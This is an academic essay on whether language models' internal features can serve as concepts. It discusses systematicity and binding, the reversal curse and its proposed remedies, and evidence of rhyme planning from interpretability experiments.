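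## Whether features recombine into new structured contents

Someone who thinks that John is happy and Harry is sad has to apply the concept HAPPY to John and not to Harry. If a network represented this thought just by activating four features, "John", "Harry", "happy" and "sad", the same four would be active for the thought that John is sad and Harry is happy. For features to serve as concepts, something in the network must also represent how they are combined.

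### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

This worry is much older than language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, started from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that neural networks face a dilemma:

1. If a network has no structured representations, it cannot explain systematicity, because nothing about it makes one of these abilities come with the other.
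2. If it does have them, it merely implements a classical symbol system, like the one in an ordinary computer. The symbols then explain the thinking, and the network only explains how the hardware runs them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called a representation structured if it has parts with contents of their own. When a classical machine writes "A and B", the symbol for A is part of what it writes, so a single rule can derive P from any expression of the form "P and Q". In the simple network they compare it with, one node stands for "A and B" and another stands for A. Activity in the first node causes activity in the second, but neither node is part of the other. Only the first node's label has parts, and the network would run the same way under any other labels.

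An SAE unit labelled "blue square" therefore need not contain BLUE, just as the detector for hawks diving on beetles need not involve HAWK.

The systematicity argument is partly about explanation, which makes it harder to refute. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could use all four perfectly by storing them as a list, but a list could just as easily have had three entries, so it doesn't explain why every mind that speaks this language has all four. A system that builds sentences out of a, b and R gets all four unless a special rule blocks one.

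*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) treats the first horn of the dilemma as a prediction that networks will fail tests of recombination that people pass. It also mentions that both horns can be read as a single complaint that networks cannot explain compositionality. Test scores could refute the prediction, but answering the complaint requires looking inside the network.

### Why a list of active features is not a thought

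Suppose a network has directions r, b, s and c for red, blue, square and circle, and represents a scene by adding them up. A red square next to a blue circle gives

(r + s) + (b + c)

and a blue square next to a red circle gives

(b + s) + (r + c)

These sums are equal. If the four directions are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, both scenes are represented as (1, 1, 1, 1). No probe could recover which shape was red, because the sum doesn't contain that information. An SAE could still correctly detect all four features in both cases. Binding means keeping track of which property belongs to which object, and the difficulty of doing this is called the binding problem.

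Features that include roles can distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". One unit would represent John as the person who loves or hates, and another would represent John as the person who is loved or hated. But Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would still activate the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Giving every complete combination its own unit would separate these, but 1,000 names and 100 verbs form 100 million combinations like "John loves Mary", about three times the number of entries in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

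Paul Smolensky, one of the main opponents of Fodor and Pylyshyn, proposed multiplying vectors instead. Suppose red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), and square is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1). Binding a colour to a shape means multiplying every number in the colour vector by every number in the shape vector, which gives a table with two rows and two columns. For the red square and blue circle, the two tables add up to the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the blue square and red circle, they add up to (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two scenes now have different representations.

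Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had often tried to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. The binding problem shows that adding features together isn't enough to produce structured contents. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network does anything more.

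### Binding vectors in language models

A transformer keeps a separate activation vector for every token, so it can hold "red" at the word "square" and "blue" at the word "circle" without adding them all into one vector. It must still match up things that appear in different parts of the text.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages about where people live. In one, Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand, and the model must then name the city where Bob lives. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. The activations for Bob and Thailand, the second pair, would then be roughly

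Bob: f(Bob) + p₂

Thailand: f(Thailand) + q₂

where f(Bob) and f(Thailand) carry the contents, and p₂ and q₂ are the tags for the second person and the second country. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

They tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta. To rule out that the model relied on word order, they altered the position information attached to the two people, or to the two countries, until the pair had in effect swapped places. The answers barely changed. They then estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, and used it to swap the tags while leaving the contents unchanged. If the proposal is right, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original passage.

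| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, which would be very surprising if the interventions had simply damaged the model. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

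The tags also worked outside the task they came from. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's tags with others. Tags from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, tags from a task about fruit gave 0.80, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Tags from a task with longer descriptions of people gave 0.47, which was still above the 0.33 expected from guessing.

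This is good evidence of reusable parts. "France" makes the same contribution whether it goes with Alice or Bob, and the tag makes the same contribution whatever it is attached to. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model tested from two families, although a model bound things differently on one question-answering task. However, the test passages were short and followed a template, and matching people to countries is easier than keeping track of who loves whom, where the same person can fill either role.

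The result suggests that lists of labelled features could miss the structure of a thought even when the model represents that structure. If Alice and Bob exchanged countries, the same "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand" features could be active in both passages. The difference would be in the tags, which someone who labels features by looking for a shared topic might overlook.

### A network that learned to bind

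In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked how binding developed in a small transformer as they trained it from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program assigned letters to numbers or other letters and ended with a query for one letter's value. For example, if the lines include k = 2, j = k and w = j, then w is 2. These chains of assignments had up to four steps, and every program also contained irrelevant assignments.

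For the first 800 steps of training, the network learned little except that the answer should be a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then learned a shortcut, giving the number on the first or second line, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Much later it began to follow the chains, and its final accuracy was above 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

To find out how, the researchers made a copy of each program with a different number at the start of the chain. They then moved activations from the copy's run into the original's, one place at a time. Wherever the activations carried the number, the network's answer changed to the new one. On programs where the shortcut failed, a few attention heads moved the number along the chain from line to line, mostly between layers 6 and 9. One head handled two different steps, so the network didn't use a wholly separate mechanism for each step.

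Wu and colleagues also found that the network represented values and names separately. They identified 10 directions that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the letter. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the intended effect on the answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the letter directions did so 87% of the time. Variables in ordinary computer programs work similarly, since any name can go with any value.

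The result partly supports both sides of the old dispute. The same architecture was unsystematic at 56% accuracy and systematic at 99.9%, so Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the architecture alone does not guarantee systematicity. But the network learned the mechanism in training, without anyone building in a symbol system, because following the chains gave better answers.

The network also kept its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it often sent that number straight to the end without following the chain. Its near-perfect score therefore came partly from the shortcut and partly from binding. The network was trained only on these programs, so it is weaker evidence about language models than Feng and Steinhardt's experiments.

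### Tests of recombination

Behavioural tests can cover many more combinations than researchers could trace inside a network. But a language model's training data may contain something similar to almost any sentence a researcher can think of. Researchers therefore train networks on artificial datasets and hold back certain combinations for testing.

Millière and Buckner distinguish tests of lexical generalisation from tests of structural generalisation. Lexical generalisation means using known words in new places within familiar structures, and standard transformers do this almost perfectly on artificial benchmarks. Structural generalisation means handling structures that never occurred in training, such as a longer string of phrases like "the cat on the mat in the house". Standard transformers failed at this almost completely, but some of the failure seems to come from the benchmarks, where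 a structure often coincided with a particular position in the answer and networks learned the position. When researchers removed such accidental cues without changing the meanings, the networks did much better.

Lake and Baroni (2023) made the best-known attempt to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn with behavioural evidence, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer on 100,000 tasks, each with its own small invented language. In one language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat the previous item three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. The network is given some examples from a new language and must interpret a combination that isn't among them. It cannot succeed by memorising what "dax" means, because the meaning changes from one language to the next.

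Lake and Baroni gave a test of this kind to 25 people, who answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The network scored 82.4% when the researchers sampled from its possible answers, and 100% in the best run when they took only its top answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, though the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in its training. On standard benchmarks, it got fewer than 1% of the lexical items wrong but failed every structural item.

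Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the same examples but changed the question, using 100 different patterns. The network was right on 51 patterns regardless of which words stood for which colours, right on 24 only for some assignments, and always wrong on 25.

Some of the network's failures depended on details that should make no difference. On one pattern, it was right 62% of the time when the colour it had to use in a new way was green, but only 16% of the time when the colour was yellow. It could learn words that meant "repeat N times" when N was between two and eight, the range used in its training, but not when N was one or nine. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", even though its training included shorter and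 longer rules.

Lake and Baroni had already said that their method does not extend to tasks unlike those in training. Nobody has tested people on the 100 patterns, and people were wrong about a fifth of the time on the original test. Still, it would be very strange for a person to grasp "three times" but not "once". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also denies that neural networks yet have human-like compositionality. But Lake and Baroni's network has only 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of a few invented words, so its failures are weak evidence about current language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas also cite GPT-4's score of 58% on the task, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

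Experiments on general-purpose language models are more relevant to the second horn of the dilemma. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task in which people learn an invented word, such as "wudsy", from sets of example objects that vary in size, colour and shape. An object might be wudsy if it is blue, if it is blue or small but not both, or if it is the only medium-sized object in its set. After each set, people find out which objects were wudsy and can revise their guess.

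Loo and colleagues gave language models the same task in words. The models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier theory, which starts with symbols such as AND, OR and NOT and searches for combinations that fit the examples. The models' predictions about the rules people arrive at also differed from the theory's, so they were probably not just implementing it internally. If this is right, there is a third option besides the two in the dilemma, because a network could combine properties as well as people do without implementing the classical account. The experiments don't show how the models combine properties, since a good match with human answers doesn't reveal whether a model contains anything like an OR feature.

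### Steering one feature and steering two

If SAE features are parts that a model combines, it should be possible to change one without changing the rest of the content. For example, steering a "past tense" feature should put a sentence in the past tense without making it gloomier.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this in two small models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, using artificial sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to at most one of these four properties, though each property was spread over many features, and a probe for a property kept improving until it could use about ten of them. But steering a single feature usually changed several properties at once, even when the SAE's training sentences had mixed the properties evenly.

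Although the features affected separate parts of activation space, steering one could still disturb the others, because a later component may combine them. Suppose tense and sentiment have perpendicular unit directions t and p, and a later unit that promotes cheerful words computes 2(p · h) + (t · h) from the activations h. Adding t to h raises the unit's value by 1, so steering tense also promotes cheerful words, even though t has no component along p.

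The effect of steering two features together is therefore hard to predict. Adding "red" at strength α and "square" at strength β turns h into h + αr + βs. If the passage is about one object, the model might well start writing about a red square, but if it is about two, adding "red" everywhere doesn't specify which of them should be red, which is the binding problem again.

A better experiment would use a passage about a square and a circle, and add the "red" feature at the token for one shape and the "blue" feature at the token for the other. The researchers would ask the model what colour each shape is, then swap the two features and ask again. If the features compose, the colours in the model's answers should swap too, while its answers about the shapes' sizes should stay the same.

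Feng and Steinhardt did something close to this with whole activation vectors. They replaced the activations for "France" in one passage with those for a different country from another passage. The model then answered the question about Alice with the new country's capital and still answered correctly about Bob. It had combined the country from one passage with Alice from the other. This doesn't show whether any SAE feature can be recombined in the same way, because an activation vector contains everything the model has computed at that token.

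### Whether systematic behaviour is enough

One reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn is that a model's internal workings don't matter if it handles new combinations as well as people do. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) argues that a test of behaviour doesn't establish what a network's representations are like, and that confusing systematic behaviour with systematic representations has led to conflicting claims about what networks can do.

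Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, finds a related ambiguity in the phrase "the systematicity of thought", which he says has four senses. He distinguishes the activity of thinking from what someone thinks, and the structure of a single thought from the structure of a whole body of thought. He uses the first distinction to resist Fodor's inference from systematic thought to an inner language. Two thoughts, such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", can be related in content whatever medium a thinker uses to think them.

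Meeting the behavioural standard may be enough to defend the claim that a model has concepts. It gives much less support to the claim that the model's features are those concepts, because that claim is about how the model represents things internally. The machine that stored every thought as a separate item would meet the standard without having any such features. Supporting the claim about features requires evidence like Feng and Steinhardt's, which shows the same part doing the same job in different combinations.

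In *From Found to Designed*, a position paper without new experiments, Shani (2026) objects that no mechanism in language models requires their features to compose systematically. This seems right about the architecture, given how long Wu and colleagues' network relied on a shortcut. But a model can learn to compose features systematically even if its architecture doesn't require it. Text often describes several people or things at once, and a model that mixes them up will predict the next word badly, so training pushes it to learn to bind each attribute to the right person or thing.

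A classical system probably does no better in this respect. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that compositional representations do not guarantee systematicity. A symbol system whose rules allow "John" only as the subject of a sentence could represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Shani likewise accepts that building explicit concepts into a model would not ensure that they combine by reusable rules. If having concepts required an architecture that guarantees systematicity, symbol systems might not have them either.

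Queloz thinks recent progress has made Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge much easier to meet, but that a harder one remains. His "hard systematicity challenge" is to build networks whose thoughts form a consistent, coherent and comprehensive whole that rests on few principles. A model could handle every new combination of parts and still fail this challenge, for example by saying in one conversation that a bridge is in Lisbon and in another that the same bridge is in San Francisco. This would matter a great deal to anyone relying on its answers, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept BRIDGE, because the two statements contradict each other only if both are about the same bridge.

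## What the reversal curse shows about recombination

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found more generally that language models that learn a fact from sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Both questions about Tom Cruise involve the same two people and the same family relationship, so the failure looks like a violation of the generality constraint.

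### The experiments of 2023

The Tom Cruise example is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how often GPT-4's training data gave the fact in each order. Berglund and colleagues therefore invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and paraphrased each fact 30 times without changing the order. Every description was supposed to fit exactly one person, so the reversed questions had a single right answer. They also included 30 other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of this and asked it questions in both orders. The largest version gave these results:

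| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question gave the description, the model didn't even assign the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the same dataset. Model size made no difference, and training a small version of GPT-3 on 40,000 documents didn't help.

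To test real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. This gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked about the same pairs in reverse, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. The comparison is a little unfair, since it includes only parents whom GPT-4 had already named. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

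### Why the reverse fact is missing

These models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. A sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington's name and ends with her film trains the network to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training therefore changes the network's representation of Daphne Barrington to include information about the film, but doesn't change its representation of the film to include information about her.

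Suppose a very simple network stores facts in a table of scores, with a column for each name it can read and a row for each name it can write. It learns about three directors and their three films, always with the director first. Training raises the score for each director's own film to 4 and leaves every other score at 0. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If it reads a director's name and has to choose a film, the right one gets

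e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 0.96

If the model is given the name of a film and has to choose among the three directors, each director scores 0 and so gets a probability of one third. The right director is no more likely than the wrong ones, as in the experiment with GPT-3.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proved that something similar happens in a simplified transformer with one layer. When this model is trained on facts in only one order, it gives the correct name exactly the same score as the other names on reversed questions. Full-sized models are much more complicated, but studies of how they recall facts also suggest that they store facts in one direction. For example, when researchers edited a fact inside a model, the edit didn't carry over to the reverse question.

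### Whether the curse breaks the generality constraint

The argument against the models starts from the premise that anyone who can think that Daphne Barrington directed the film must have concepts of her, of the film and of directing. Thinking that the film's director is Daphne Barrington takes no other concepts, so anyone who can think the first thought can also think this one. But GPT-3 never gave her name when asked who directed the film. The argument concludes that GPT-3 must lack at least one of the concepts, even though it can complete the original sentence.

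This argument assumes that a model can't entertain a thought if it can't produce it as an answer. But the generality constraint is about entertaining thoughts, not knowing them to be true, and the model may only have failed to recall the answer.

In another version of the experiment, Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt in one order, along with three worked examples of the task, and asked for it in the reverse order. All four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 97% in one. The models could therefore produce the reversed statement for the right person when they didn't have to retrieve the fact from their weights.

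The reversed sentence also may not express a new thought. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" express different thoughts, since one could be true and the other false. But "Daphne Barrington is the director of the film" and "The director of the film is Daphne Barrington" must either both be true or both be false. If they express the same thought, a model that can entertain one can entertain the other, and the constraint is satisfied. If they express different thoughts, we need evidence that the model can't entertain the second, and the experiment with the prompt suggests that it can.

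Some models do fail even when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, a sentence about a father and son and then the start of the reversed sentence. GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability to a wrong name than to the right one. The argument from the generality constraint is stronger against a model like this, because a failure to recall the fact from training can't explain the mistake.

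Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, studied how models develop the ability to reverse a relation. They trained small models from scratch on short texts about invented people, many of them relatives. They then gave the models a sentence saying that one person was the father of another, neither of whom was in the training data, and asked them to complete a sentence saying whose son the second person was. Models trained on 2,000 groups of people almost always failed. With 10,000 groups, the models were right 95% of the time when each group was described in ten ways, but only 13.5% of the time when each was described in one.

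The successful models had learned how "father" relates to "son" in general and could apply this to new people, which is the kind of recombination the generality constraint requires. Yet autoregressive models did much worse on facts from training when a question reversed the order of the names. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse comes mainly from left-to-right training, not from a failure to learn what the relations mean.

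### Recall in newer models and in people

The reversal curse is much weaker in newer models for well-known facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply the missing name. They then asked about the stored facts in both orders. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original order and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from about 9 percentage points to 2. It may be smaller in OpenAI's newer models.

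These figures may hide the reversal curse, because famous facts occur in training data many times and often in both orders. To control the order, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities from 2023. The model failed completely on reversed questions when it answered without reasoning, even with 16 attempts.

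Calderon and colleagues argue that the problem is recall, because models can recognise answers they can't produce. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the originals, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) had also found that models could handle reversed facts in this format. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions. But a model that had stored the fact in only one direction could pass the same test. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall where it first played. So although the results are good evidence that the model can connect the band with the description, they are poor evidence that it has stored a link from the club to the band.

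Reasoning can work in the same way. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini to reason before answering, which let it answer some reversed questions about the invented celebrities. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model listed one celebrity after another, recalled what each was known for and rejected those who didn't fit. This method fails if the right name never comes up or if the model gets a description wrong, and the model did much worse than when it had all the facts in its prompt.

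Even the names the model rejected help test whether it meets the generality constraint. To decide that an architect was not the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model had to combine the architect with a description it had learned about someone else. It did this for many people in a row.

People's recall also has a direction. Most of us find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, and psychologists have found similar effects with other sequences. There is some evidence that the two directions use different mechanisms, since changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected only backward recall. But we wouldn't say someone lacks a concept of the letter P because they have to run through part of the alphabet to work out what comes before Q. People can also fail to recall a name while being confident they would recognise it, which Calderon and colleagues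 compare to the models' success on multiple-choice questions.

The comparison with people is limited because the order of the alphabet is part of what we learn, whereas word order in a sentence about a film director is usually incidental. Someone who has just learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film can normally say who directed it. Berglund and colleagues don't know of any effect in people as extreme as the complete failure they found in GPT-3. Human recall shows that a directional memory is compatible with having concepts, but not that people and models have the same kind of memory.

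### One entity with two representations

In nearly all the successes so far, both names were already in the model's context, whether in the prompt, the multiple-choice options or the model's own earlier reasoning. The curse appears when only one name is in context and the model has to produce the other from memory. A stronger version of the argument is therefore still possible, about how a network represents an entity.

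Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that a transformer represents the same entity differently depending on its role in a sentence. When "Tom Cruise" is the subject, the network builds a representation of him from the tokens it reads. When he is the object, the network needs an internal state that leads it to produce those tokens. Ordinary training doesn't require the two representations to match. If they don't, the network has no single representation of Tom Cruise that it can use in both positions.

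This would be a more serious problem for the claim that features are concepts. Evans's argument for the generality constraint relies on a thinker using the same ability whenever it thinks about John. A network with separate items for reading about John and for producing his name might still answer questions about him correctly, but it would not be using the single ability that Evans requires.

Wang and Sun tested their explanation by comparing networks that used entities' names with networks that worked directly on a vector for each entity. The networks given vectors learned to answer reversed questions, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so a score of 1 means the right answer always came first. The networks that used names scored 0.0%. So transformers can learn to reverse facts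 if each entity already has a consistent representation, but they don't seem to develop such representations on their own from this kind of training.

Their second explanation is entanglement: the representations of different entities overlap, so learning about one can interfere with another. Their remedy for both problems uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which trains a network to predict a representation of the missing item instead of the words for it. This encourages the network to use the same kind of representation for the entities it reads and the entities it predicts. The design overcame the curse without training on reversed data, and adding memory layers that keep the representations of entities separate improved the results further.

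The experiments are good evidence that inconsistent representations can cause the curse, but weaker evidence that large language models lack any shared representation of an entity. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for instance, seems to be involved both when the model reads about the bridge and, at least under strong steering, when it writes about it. To test whether the feature is also involved in writing without steering, researchers could ask the model which orange bridge crosses the strait at San Francisco and check whether the feature becomes active before the model writes the name.

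### Remedies and the facts they store

The simplest remedy is to train the model on every fact in both orders. This works for the facts that researchers reverse, but it doesn't seem to teach the model to reverse others. In one experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini on a set of facts along with reversals and other consequences of those facts, which another model had written out. Gemini improved slightly on reversed questions about those facts. On a second set of facts without such additions, it did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

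Ma and colleagues found a less obvious remedy, which they call the identity bridge. They added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, without reversing any facts. A language model with a billion parameters then answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

It may seem strange that such empty statements help, but the table of scores suggests why. Take a table for a married couple, Alice and Bob. "Alice's husband is Bob" fills in the entry for reading "Alice" and writing "Bob". The identity statements fill in the entries for reading and writing "Alice", and for reading and writing "Bob". Only the entry for reading "Bob" and writing "Alice" is still empty:

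| | Read "Alice" | Read "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Alice" | 1 | ? |
| Write "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

In Ma and colleagues' simplified transformer, training favours tables with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a table's singular values and tends to be lower when its rows and columns follow fewer separate patterns. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, if the missing entry is 0, and 2 if it is 1. Training therefore favours a 1, even though the training data included no statement that Bob's wife was Alice. The remedy also fits Wang and Sun's explanation, since an identity statement trains the network to connect "Alice" as an input with "Alice" as an output.

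A third remedy changes what the model has to predict. Models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides. When the hidden word is the first name in the sentence, the model has to predict A from B. Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several steps, learn in a similar way, and the curse affects them much less.

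This doesn't fully explain their success, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out. Filling in the first name in "A is B" is a different task from filling in the last name in "B is A", because the names are in different positions. They show that in a model with one layer, the contribution of B to the score for A is

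α × Y(A, B)

where Y(A, B) is how strongly B supports A, regardless of their positions, and α is how much attention the model pays to B. Training on the first task increases Y(A, B), which the model can then use for the second. But Y(B, A), the support that A gives to B, is a separate number. The model can use each link in either word order, yet it still has to learn the two links separately.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. On the invented celebrities, a version of BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly, and an autoregressive model, Gemma 3 4B, reached 45.0% with training that hid some of the words. Ordinary training gave almost 0%. When the researchers repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reversed question would ask for, both models' accuracy fell to 0%. The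 models had learned to answer from B to A only because training had made them predict A from B.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states just before answering a question and its reverse, and found that the two states were far apart. They then trained a linear probe on the differences between states to test whether the step from a fact to its reverse was distinctive. In Gemma, the probe couldn't tell this step apart from the step to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models probably store two directional facts instead of one fact they can use in both directions, though a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection.

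The comparison of internal states is less convincing than the experiment with hidden names, because a network about to write "Daphne Barrington" should be in a different state from one about to write the title of her film, even if both answers come from a single stored fact. The experiment with hidden names supports the same conclusion without relying on that comparison.

A network could store a fact about Daphne Barrington twice and use the same representation of her both times, so it needn't have two concepts of her. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared states for whole facts, so their results are compatible with either a shared representation of her or the two separate ones that Wang and Sun describe.

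## Using a concept when nothing in the input prompts it

In most of the experiments on recall, a model could connect a name with a fact only when the name was in its input. People can also think about things that nothing around them has brought up. Someone in a meeting can wonder whether the Golden Gate Bridge ever closes in high winds, though nobody has mentioned bridges or the weather. Elisabeth Camp argues that having concepts requires this ability, which is called stimulus independence. A thinker must be able to recombine its representations, and also to form many of the recombined thoughts when the things they are about are absent and no stimulus triggers them. Camp describes creatures that fail this condition as "passive reactors".

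The condition has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a creature passes if it can think about nectar while no nectar is affecting its senses, so that it could have the same thought even if the nectar were gone. The strong reading also requires the creature to generate the thought actively, without something else triggering it. A honeybee that watches another bee's dance and then flies to distant flowers passes on the weak reading, since it represents nectar it hasn't yet encountered. But it fails on the strong reading if only dances and flowers can ever make it represent nectar.

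### What counts as a stimulus for a language model

If the stimulus is the thing itself, such as an actual bridge, a text-only model trivially passes the test on the weak reading, because no bridge ever acts on the model directly. Even the imaginary "fog" unit would pass, so this version of the test can't distinguish concepts from detectors.

If the stimulus is the text the model reads, the test is very hard for a model to pass, because the text and the model's weights together determine every activation. Chance normally enters only when the software picks the next word from the model's probabilities. Without any text, the model computes nothing. On this view, a chatbot depends on its prompt as the bee depends on the dance.

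People's thoughts have causes too, and a thought can be someone's own even if something prompted it. A woman who imagines a beach because a friend asks her to is still using BEACH with no beach in sight. A model's output also becomes part of its input, so during a long answer most of that input may be text the model wrote.

A fairer test would be whether a model can activate a feature because its task calls for it, while the text it is processing is about something else. Ideally, the prompt wouldn't mention what the feature represents, and the feature would then affect what the model does.

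### A rhyme chosen in advance

To write a good couplet, a model has to end the second line on a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could improvise until the last word, or choose that word early and write towards it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates which method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

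The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the network's neurons with a dictionary of 30 million features. They then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features that respond to the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

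To check that the model used these features, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature instead, making the change at each token in turn. It affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model chose wording that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

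The "rabbit" feature led to different sentences in different poems, whereas the "fog" unit promotes the same word whatever the task. This variation is better evidence of a concept than a fixed response would be. In a poem about boxes of books, the model wrote about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". In another poem, the line ended with "hare", which suggests that the feature carries some of the word's meaning as well as its sound.

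The "rabbit" feature was active without any rabbit in the text, but the prompt contained two strong cues for it, a carrot and the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

Later work suggests that this kind of planning varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) found circuits in other language models that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of more than ten sizes. The probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced the activations at the line break, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on the information there.

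*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet it in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. With couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

A more recent Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, met the standard in at least one couplet. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave the model a first line about a soldier marching into the night, and it ended the second with "the coming fight". When they swapped the model's internal direction for "fight" with the one for "light", it ended the line with "morning light" instead, changing the word before the rhyme to suit the new plan.

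### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Writing a couplet calls for a rhyme, but copying a sentence about a painting gives a model no reason to represent aquariums. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic told nine Claude models to write out a given sentence and nothing else while thinking about an unrelated word. In the comparison condition, they told the models not to think about the word.

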